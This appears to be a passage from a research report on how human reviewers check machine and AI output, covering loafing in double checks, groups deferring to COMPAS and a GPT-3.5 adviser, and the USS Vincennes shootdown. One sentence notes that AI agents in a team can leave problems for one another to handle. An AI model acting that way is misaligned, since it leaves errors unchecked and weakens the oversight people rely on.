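Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E, using a small window that sharpened one part of the image at a time. This let the software record where they looked and for how long. With blinded checking, solo inspectors found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%. Two solo inspectors working independently would together have found about 64%, so the pairs showed no sign of loafing.

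In a further experiment, second inspectors saw marks from a supposed colleague whose behaviour Cymek had scripted. The colleague marked every letter correctly for three quarters of the session, then stopped marking any. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on an image, not significantly less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. Those in the first position spent 8.9 seconds. Of the last nine letters, which had no marks, second inspectors found an average of 3.05 and solo inspectors 3.21. Cymek suggests that loafing is weaker when people have no other task competing for their effort. But most groups had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate amount of loafing.

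Pairs in this experiment found 67% of the last nine letters, but Cymek calculated that figure by combining the letters second inspectors found with those found by real first inspectors whose marks the second inspectors had never seen. The figure therefore does not show how well people search when a real colleague has marked some of the targets and missed others.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), another Berlin experiment, replaced the scripted colleague with a robot arm. In the experiment, 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The robot supposedly inspected the boards first and marked every defect correctly until the last quarter of the session, when it missed five. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2.

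The two groups searched equally large areas of the boards and took equally long. The most likely explanation is that students with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what it showed. If so, a company that counts clicks or minutes to check on its reviewers may see no decline even as they miss more errors. Planting known errors and counting how many each person finds would be a better test.

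It is less clear whether this was social loafing. The students may have relied on the robot as people rely on any automated aid, or they may have stopped expecting unmarked defects after 240 images without one. People miss rare targets more often than common ones. The evidence for a difference is also weak, because the reported test statistic (Z = −1.83) is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

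### When partners compensate for each other

People sometimes work harder with a partner than alone, and they tend to do so when the partner performs badly. Psychologists call this social compensation. In an experiment Cymek describes, people checked a document that a colleague had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the colleague was highly reliable, but not if the colleague was less reliable. In a materials-testing experiment, some inspectors were told they were following a highly experienced colleague, who had found only 66% of the flaws. They detected as many flaws as inspectors who had heard nothing about their colleague. The errors they saw apparently influenced them more than the colleague's reputation did.

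It makes some sense to check a weak colleague more closely than a strong one, because there is more to find. But then the rare mistakes of a very good colleague, or a very good machine, get the least scrutiny. Airport security partly addresses this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, so that screeners encounter threats more often. An organisation that reviews AI output could plant wrong outputs in the same way. It would then also have results for each reviewer, which kept people checking in Cymek's 2018 experiment.

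### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested the practice with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses prepared and gave medicines in simulated two-hour sessions that included planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs.

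Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. If two nurses had each checked as carefully as they did alone, and their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 89%. The results differed greatly by experience. Experienced nurses caught 82.5% with double checks and 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years of practice caught 67.0% with double checks and 73.0% alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

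The researchers also compared how each nurse performed when checking alone and when checking as the first of two. Newer nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone. They may have counted on a colleague to catch what they missed, which would fit the finding that people ease off when a partner seems reliable. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and the researchers concluded that hospitals might gain more from improving single checks.

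Few double checks on hospital wards are independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), researchers observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. According to Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, only about 1% of these were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, a nurse shared information that could influence the colleague's check. The researchers found no significant association between double-checking and errors, but because so few checks were independent, this result mostly concerns checks that the first nurse may have influenced.

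Nurses skip checks for reasons other than loafing. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Individual feedback won't help much on a ward where nobody is free to do the second check.

### Dividing responsibility between a physician and an AI

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether physicians work differently depending on who is held responsible for mistakes when they share a task with an AI. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, they saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

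Three of the groups read statements dividing responsibility between the physician and the AI's developers. One statement made the physician fully responsible, and another split responsibility equally. The third, "dynamic" arrangement reminded physicians of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI. The control group had no such arrangement.

| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
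|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making physicians fully responsible did not improve their diagnoses, which counts against the idea that liability alone keeps people alert. Physicians under equal responsibility were less accurate than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The mismatch between their confidence and accuracy was too large to be due to chance. The reminder at disagreements significantly improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy.

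Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than physicians in the other groups. The groups had started with similar accuracy, so the revisions probably helped in the reminder group and did little good, or some harm, in the equal-responsibility group. Physicians who received reminders may have examined the AI's reasoning before agreeing with it. But any prompt to look again might have worked just as well, and the trial didn't test one that left out responsibility.

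Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they present diffusion of responsibility only as a plausible explanation. They filed their analysis plan before collecting data but registered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. Each group had 24 physicians, who worked on written cases with nobody at risk, so the result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it.

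Skitka's "Verify" prompt accompanied every instruction and had no effect. By contrast, a reminder that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree also shows the physician which case needs attention. It cannot help when both make the same mistake, because it will not appear.

### Naming one reviewer

Meta has run a large-scale test of the simplest remedy for diffusion of responsibility, which is to ask one person instead of a group. At least one colleague must accept a programmer's change before it goes into the company's software, and the programmer can ask either a particular person or a whole team to review it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that when a request went to a team, each member could assume that somebody else would respond.

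In spring 2023, Meta ran a randomised experiment with 12,500 developers. For half of them, when a code change was assigned only to a team, the software also named one reviewer, chosen at random from the three people it ranked most suitable. These changes spent 11.6% less time in review. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time on each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. One developer objected that the assignments would take time away from other reviews, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not wait significantly longer. Meta then adopted the method for every change assigned only to a team.

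The experiment measured speed, not the number of errors reviewers caught, so it is good evidence that a named person starts sooner but does not show whether that person checks more carefully.

Evidence from Mozilla complicates the case for naming individuals. Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, analysed about 66,000 changes to its Firefox browser. Changes sent to a group, where any member could review them, were less likely to break something that already worked than changes sent to individuals, and took about as long to be accepted.

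Authors chose whom to ask, or automatic rules chose based on features such as which files had changed, so the comparison was not randomised. Kucera and colleagues adjusted for many differences, including the size of a change and the team involved, but changes sent to groups may still be safer in ways the data do not capture. A group request may also reach the person who knows the code best, whom the author might not have thought to ask. Meta's method keeps some of that advantage because it picks from several suitable reviewers before making one responsible.

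Making one person responsible for a review does not give that person more time to do it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. Meta now lets software approve some low-risk changes without a human reviewer, so that people can concentrate on the riskier ones. Engineers later reverse the automatically approved changes a third as often as other changes, though a lower rate is to be expected because they were selected for low risk. Automation does not remove the problem of shared responsibility, because AI agents in a team can also leave problems for one another to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines this pattern.

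## What happens when a group discusses an AI recommendation

Most of the reviewers described so far reached their verdicts separately, but committees, juries and crews discuss a case and give one answer. If the person who spots an error in the machine's output loses the argument or never speaks up, the group accepts the wrong output. The best-known theory of why this happens is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971.

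### Janis's model

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes and then criticises Janis's account of how groupthink arises. Janis thought that groupthink required a cohesive group, but that cohesion alone was not enough to cause it. He argued that certain organisational faults make it more likely: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred option, it has no orderly way of deciding, and its members share a background and ideology. He thought stress also makes it more likely, such as when the group faces an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or has low confidence after recent failures.

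Under these conditions, members start to seek agreement for its own sake. Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters, and believe everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information.

The symptoms lead to seven faults in the decision. The group considers too few options and too few objectives. It does not re-examine the option it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, reads the results selectively, and makes no plan for what could go wrong.

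Janis built the model from four American decisions that ended badly: the weak defence of Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam. He contrasted them with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

### How the theory has fared

Janis knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for symptoms of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller cite research showing that people who learn of a bad outcome tend to infer a bad process. Clark McCauley later reanalyzed Janis's cases and found that every group he examined was cohesive and under outside threat, including the two that had decided well, so neither condition could explain why the others had failed.

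The most rigorous case study, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, compared ten historical decisions with ideal profiles of good and bad group processes. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that the study confirmed how Janis had sorted his cases and linked the drive for agreement to faults in organisation and procedure, but found no support for cohesion or stress as causes. The study relied on accounts by historians, who also knew how the decisions had turned out.

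Esser also reviewed eleven laboratory studies, most of which varied how cohesive a group was or how its leader behaved. Cohesion had weak or inconsistent effects. In one experiment, members of the less cohesive groups withheld more information, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Leadership had more consistent effects. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution usually discussed fewer options and facts. There was also some evidence that poor decision procedures cause groupthink. Aldag and Fuller object that the leadership result is close to true by definition, because a group whose leader closes off alternatives will survey them incompletely.

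Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years. Few of the experiments had produced the bad decisions that are supposed to characterize groupthink, and none had confirmed the full chain of causes. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the groupthink model's predictions in one experiment. According to Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, two had significant support, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. About one of 23 would be significant by chance alone.

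The theory's defenders can reply that students who have just met and are making a hypothetical decision are a poor stand-in for a war cabinet. Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory. But if the student studies are discounted, the evidence for the theory comes mainly from the historical cases.

Diagnosing groupthink whenever a team agrees on something false is risky, because confidence and pressure to agree are also common in groups that decide well. Janis wanted to see nearly all the symptoms, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the faults in decision-making that result from it.

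The findings on leaders may be the most useful for AI. In one experiment that Esser describes, groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had stated early, although members privately agreed with it less. An AI recommendation that appears before anyone has spoken is similar to that leader's early statement. The groupthink experiments did not test this comparison, but later work on groups with AI advisers is relevant to it.

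### Shared facts and early preferences

Two narrower explanations have better support. One is that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this with a task now called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that they hold separately.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, had teams of three choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad. Every member knew all of Gamma's bad points and all of the other candidates' good ones, but most of the remaining facts were known to only one person. Each member therefore saw three good and three bad points for Gamma, but four good and two bad for every rival, so anyone who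 decided alone would probably choose the wrong candidate.

Twenty-five student teams did the task without AI, and seven (28%) chose Gamma, about as many as would by guessing. The teams mentioned 58% of the facts that all members had, but only 39% of those that one member had. Part of this gap arises because three people can bring up a shared fact and only one can bring up an unshared one, but the effect on the decision is the same whatever the cause.

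The other explanation is that groups defend the preferences they start with. Of the 25 teams, 23 chose a candidate that at least one member had favoured before the discussion. Seven teams chose Gamma, the right answer, and only one of them did so without a member who already favoured Gamma.

Groups also look for new information in a one-sided way. In experiments that Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues published in 2000, groups that could request further articles about a decision preferred those that supported their provisional choice. The preference was stronger when more members had made that choice beforehand. If an AI's recommendation gives every member the same first impression, the group starts out like the groups that showed the strongest preference.

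### Judging reoffending risk with an algorithm

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. Both had the same AI adviser, COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

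Each participant first judged eight practice cases after seeing COMPAS's prediction, and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. COMPAS was right on five of the eight. Then 93 people judged six new cases alone, while 92 groups discussed theirs in a chatroom and had to agree on one answer for each. Everyone saw the defendant's age, sex, race, criminal record and current charge, and COMPAS's prediction. Each correct answer earned each person 40 cents.

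| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted the AI's prediction when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI's prediction when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct final decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance were statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.45).

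Groups agreed with COMPAS more often than individuals did, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Individuals agreed with 63% of its correct predictions and 53% of its wrong ones, a gap of ten percentage points. Groups agreed with 76% of the correct predictions and 68% of the wrong ones, a gap of eight points.

Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. Groups were 13 points more accurate than individuals when COMPAS was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. At these rates, groups are more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same habits would make groups about ten points more accurate than individuals, but groups would still accept two thirds of its errors.

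### How the AI entered the discussion

Chiang and colleagues read the groups' chat logs and found that groups used the prediction in several ways, often as a starting point for discussion. One group's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction", and other groups began with a summary of the case that included the prediction. The chatroom's design encouraged this by opening with an automatic message that stated COMPAS's prediction.

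Members also cited the AI to support views they had reached on other grounds. One argued that a defendant would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, then added that the machine agreed. The prediction was probably not an independent second reason, since the speaker had seen it before forming an opinion.

The AI recommendation's third role was to break ties. In a discussion of a man charged with stealing a car, one member leaned towards predicting another offence and a second disagreed. A third said, "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member, still unsure, deferred to the others.

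Other groups overruled the prediction or never mentioned it. In one group, a member reported that the machine predicted another offence. Another member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first dated from his youth. The others gave in at once. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the AI's prediction when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody holds a strong opinion against it. The experiment did not test this idea directly, but the confidence ratings are consistent with it. When participants correctly overruled COMPAS, those in groups rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals.

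A rough calculation shows how much using the AI as a tiebreaker could raise a group's agreement with it. Suppose that each person agrees with COMPAS 60% of the time, independently of the others. In a group of three, a majority vote would raise agreement to 65%. In a pair that follows the AI whenever its members disagree, agreement would rise to 84%, because the pair rejects the prediction only when both members object. The experiment had 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, so average agreement would be 74%, almost exactly what Chiang and colleagues observed. If the pairs settled disagreements by coin toss instead, the average would be 63%.

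This could happen without anyone in those pairs feeling pressure to conform. If they treated the AI as a third vote, both people would have had to agree to overrule it, and that rule lets more errors through than a single reviewer does. The calculation shows only that this could have happened, because the published results do not separate pairs from groups of three or count how often the AI broke a tie. A team can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what to do when it cannot agree, such as sending the case to someone else.

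### Credit, fairness and diverse groups

After the last case, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, the AI and any teammates. Chiang and colleagues scaled the answers so that 1 meant an equal share. Working in a group led people to give the AI more credit for correct decisions (0.96, compared with 0.89 among people who worked alone) and themselves less (1.01, compared with 1.10). For wrong decisions, the shares of blame that people assigned to themselves and to the AI did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

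Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was about two points. This was the only one of seven fairness measures on which individuals and groups differed significantly, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Chiang and colleagues also asked whether differences in how members thought mattered. Each participant had judged eight defendants without AI days earlier. The researchers used these answers to work out how far the person treated race and the seriousness of the charge as signs of risk. They called a group diverse if no two members leaned the same way. The 13 diverse groups agreed with COMPAS 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79, but were not reliably more accurate. The diverse groups also treated otherwise identical defendants less equally, predicting reoffending less often when the defendant was Black.

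The comparison is weak evidence about diversity, though. It rests on 13 groups, and most of the diverse ones were probably pairs, because a pair met the definition much more easily than a group of three, in which all three members had to lean in different directions. The result is also hard to reconcile with the tiebreaker explanation, since members who think differently should disagree more often and so leave more decisions to the AI.

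Several features of the experiment limit how far its results extend. The participants were anonymous lay people who would never meet again. Of the 93 who worked alone, 22 had started in the group condition but their groups did not form. Groups had to reach consensus, so they could not report a split or pass the case on. The task was also very hard, and people in a pilot study without AI were right only 47.5% of the time. A panel of experienced judges would have more reason to trust its own view. COMPAS's recommendations also came with no explanation that a group could examine.

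### Teams advised by a language model

Zercher and colleagues gave the remaining 56 of their 81 teams a chatbot called Alex, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. In 28 teams, Alex had every fact about the four pilots and recommended Gamma. In the other 28, two people worked with Alex, which had only the facts a third member would have had, so it recommended one of the weaker candidates. The researchers told all 56 teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

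| Team | Unshared facts mentioned | Teams that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 39% | 28% |
| Three people and a fully informed AI | 79% | 68% |
| Two people and a partly informed AI | 58% | 29% |

The fully informed AI more than doubled the success rate. It also weakened the influence of early preferences, since many of these teams chose a candidate whom nobody had favoured at the start. About four in five followed its recommendation. But the AI had all the information, so a team could succeed just by accepting its answer. The experiment shows that teams will often give up a shared mistake when an AI recommends the right option, but not whether they would resist an AI that had all the facts and drew the wrong conclusion.

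With the partly informed AI, 41% of the teams chose the candidate it recommended. They might have picked some of these candidates anyway, since the facts favoured the same three weak options for everyone. Only 29% of the teams with this AI chose Gamma, so some that rejected its wrong recommendation still chose a weak candidate. These teams questioned the AI and discussed the candidates more than any other teams, but mostly returned to their initial views. All eight teams that chose Gamma had a member who had favoured Gamma from the start.

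These teams needed to reject the AI's recommendation but use its facts, some of which nobody else had. They discussed those facts at length, yet only 23% of the teams that got Alex to list everything it knew chose correctly. Zercher and colleagues think that people distrusted information that nobody else on the team could confirm. The Swedish screening panels that dismissed most flags raised only by the AI may have done so for a similar reason. In the experiment, distrust was partly justified because the recommendation was wrong, and the results don't show whether teams doubted the recommendation, the facts or both.

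In practice, it is hard for a team to tell whether its AI was given the whole case file or only a third of it, because the recommendation can sound equally confident either way. A team can better judge how much weight to give the recommendation if it asks which information the model has and has not been given before asking what it recommends. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, but even a capable model can recommend the wrong candidate when documents are missing.

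### When groups resist the machine better than individuals

A small study in Milan found the opposite of Chiang's main result. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had scripted its answers and explanations. Thirteen of the 19 answers were correct, including the first nine, which were meant to build the students' trust. Twenty-two students worked alone, and the others worked in groups of four. The paper reports six groups, but its statistics imply seven.

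Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. With the AI's advice, individuals finished with 69% correct, about the same as the AI. Groups that saw the advice before talking reached 79%, and groups that talked first reached 75%. Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but about as likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right.

The type of task probably explains much of the contrast with Chiang's experiment. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. When members can check an argument, the person who is right should win more disagreements, and the group has less need for a tiebreaker. It may also have helped that the Milan students privately formed their own views before seeing the AI's, while Chiang's participants saw the prediction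 along with the case.

Natali and colleagues' figures for the groups that talked first do not support their claim that discussion with peers boosted performance the most. The members' individual answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors. A minute of discussion reduced these to 32. The AI's advice, followed by another minute of discussion, then reduced them to 19, removing about twice as many errors as the first discussion had.

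Groups that talked before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but more likely to reject it when it was right. Natali and colleagues suggest that early discussion may have hardened opinions. These groups also had only one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two. Each arrangement had only three or four groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and the study gives little reason to prefer one order.

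Researchers could repeat Chiang's experiment but ask each group member for a private verdict before showing the AI's prediction. If groups then agreed with wrong predictions no more often than individuals, their over-reliance in the original experiment would seem to come more from seeing the AI's answer first than from the discussion.

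## How a shared expectation overrode correct data on USS Vincennes

A group's first answer can also come from a colleague, and the group may then keep it even when a machine's data correctly shows otherwise. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them to attack. Aegis, the system that ran the ship's radar and missiles, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it.

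Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments from General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Aegis had recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses, so Fogarty's team could compare the operators' memories with what their consoles had shown. Aegis kept no such record for the captain and his two closest advisers. Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), adds that nobody taped the main internal voice circuit, so accounts of what the crew said on it rest on memory.

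### What the crew expected

American warships were protecting tankers in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. Commanders then told captains they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. In April 1988, Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas airfield during a naval battle. In late June, Iran moved F-14s there, and they flew patrols on each of the eight days before the shootdown. Intelligence officers also warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

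Bandar Abbas was also a civilian airport. More than 1,000 airline flights crossed the Gulf each week, but warships rarely had to challenge one. Of the 150 challenges they radioed to aircraft in the month to 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military planes and two to airliners. Crews had learned from experience that an aircraft they had to challenge was probably military. Operators were also under orders to label every aircraft that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which encouraged the same assumption.

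On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the cruiser's helicopter. Vincennes and another American warship, USS Elmer Montgomery, went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

### Who was watching the aircraft

Captain Will Rogers commanded the ship from its combat information center. One senior officer helped him fight the boats. Another, whom this report calls the air adviser, sat beside Rogers, advised him about aircraft and spoke by radio to the admiral in charge of the force. An air-warfare officer was responsible for the operators who tracked aircraft. They included an identification supervisor, who worked out what each aircraft was, and an information coordinator, who passed details of each one to colleagues and other ships.

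Rogers had changed the usual arrangement for the Gulf by moving his best air-warfare specialist into the adviser's seat and leaving a less experienced officer in charge of the operators. Fogarty found that this officer acted largely as another console operator. Crist concluded that the ship had lost a double check on the operators' reports, although he thought Rogers could not have foreseen this.

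### From take-off to firing

Flight 655 was in the air for about seven minutes. The distances and altitudes below come from the ship's own records.

| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 |
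| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The air adviser told the admiral that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers decided to wait |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | The information coordinator began calling out updates at every pause |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turned the firing key five seconds into this minute |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hit |

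The F-14 label came from a badly aimed radio query. Aircraft transponders answer such queries with a code. Iranian military aircraft sometimes answered in a format called Mode II. Flight 655 could not use Mode II and answered for the whole flight in Mode III, the format that airliners use.

When the aircraft took off, the identification supervisor selected it on his console and began querying the area around Bandar Abbas. The queried area, known as the gate, did not follow the aircraft, so he had to move it by hand. He left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. In that time he received a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because radio signals were traveling unusually far in that day's weather.

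Aegis never recorded a military code from Flight 655. The information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only the Mode III reply. That should have raised doubt, but a fighter could also reply in Mode III, and the crew kept the F-14 label.

At about 10:21, an officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and the air adviser that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Fogarty's timeline records no attempt to test the suggestion, and Crowe noted that nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label. The officer had told the right people, but nobody was responsible for checking his suggestion.

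The crew saw other signs of an attack, most of which had innocent explanations. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship, but Vincennes had moved to within about a mile of the centre line of an airline route during the gunfight. The aircraft was three or four miles off that line, which Rogers thought unusual for an airliner, but the route was 20 miles wide. The departure matched no scheduled flight because Flight 655 was late.

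The pilots also did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. By his count, five of the nine warnings went out on the military distress frequency, and the fleet briefed new arrivals that airliners would not answer there. Silence was therefore about as likely from an airliner as from a fighter, so the crew should have given it little weight.

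### How one error became a team belief

Within about a minute, the crew had repeated the identification supervisor's mistake in several forms. He announced it on a voice circuit that much of the room could hear. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft on the large screens. The air adviser reported an F-14 to the admiral, the information coordinator reported one to an aircraft carrier, and some radio warnings began to address an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". The admiral agreed that Vincennes could fire after warning the aircraft, but he had no live data to check what it was.

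Anyone who looked up at the large Aegis screen would have seen the label. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe pointed out, and the label was only a colleague's conclusion. The crew overrode correct data from Aegis partly because someone had entered a mistaken identification into the same system.

Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report F-14s, which would have been a second source. The operator there denied making the report. Fogarty believed the room had probably raised the first alert, while Crist gave more weight to the denial. If the operator was right, the crew had counted one source twice.

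The information coordinator had meanwhile begun to act as a leader. According to the medical experts who advised Fogarty, the coordinator thought that the air-warfare officer was inexperienced and weak. He seems to have had some reason to, because recorded button presses show that the air-warfare officer, while preparing the missiles, pressed the wrong button five times when prompted to select a weapon. The coordinator worried that his superiors would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, so he used every gap on the circuit to remind them of it, and by the end he was shouting.

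His last reports said that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The air adviser passed them to Rogers as fact. Crist found that the adviser would have seen the aircraft was climbing if he had glanced at the read-out in front of him, but the adviser trusted his colleagues more than the console. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," he testified, adding that he had reacted to people he knew were reliable.

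Other people in the same room were still giving the right altitude. The ship's radio warnings put the aircraft at 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 feet at 10:21 and 10,000 feet at 10:22. Anyone who compared three successive warnings would have known it was climbing. But different people briefed the captain, and they did not use the warnings.

Crowe wrote that three other watchstanders supported the information coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that they may not have reached it independently. Their memories are also suspect. Several people recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet near the time of firing, but the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. At least some of the crew probably saw the number after the shootdown and later remembered seeing it before. The four witnesses' errors were probably highly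 correlated, so their agreement adds little evidence of a descent before the firing.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time focused on the gunboats. The forward gun jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other one that books and equipment fell off the desks. He normally relied on his operators to read the small displays because he thought they were better trained to do it. Crowe defended him, arguing that nobody can double-check every report in combat. But confirming the reported descent would have meant checking one number, and Crowe also wrote that the air adviser or the air-warfare officer should confirm a report that important, particularly just before the captain fires.

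### Whether the reports of a descent decided the matter

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's command and decision system, the part of Aegis that combined the radar tracks. The crew's job was to turn the data into something the captain could use, but in this case he might have done better without their interpretation.

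Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. Crist thought that the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information had been decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label it would have remained an assumed enemy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, said that the crew's errors were not crucial individually and did not appear to change the picture decisively even when taken together.

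Rogers's conduct gives Crist's view some support. By the time the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers had heard reports that it was an F-14, was closing and had not answered. The air adviser asked to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship had not detected any F-14 radar signals. Since the absence of those signals made him wait, a report that the aircraft was climbing steadily might have done so too.

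Rogers had more time when the aircraft was 20 miles away than he had two minutes later. Iran's air-launched missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship's own defences became less effective inside ten. The force's orders also warned that a suicide attacker was likely to behave normally until the last moment, so a climb could not have ruled out an attack. Even so, Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Crowe is probably right that a correct report would not have removed the danger in Rogers's mind, but it could still have affected a close decision.

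The order of events is also uncertain. The investigators placed the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The information coordinator testified that he called out falling altitudes at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away, by the recorded distances, when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, he made his first report at about the time Rogers was acting on his decision, or slightly later. But Rogers remembered the descent as one of his reasons for firing.

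### Why USS Sides did not speak

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft with its own radar. Members of its crew saw it climbing. Two of them identified it as a regular Iranian airline service and said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. Another witness described growing excitement and shouting in the room about a commercial aircraft.

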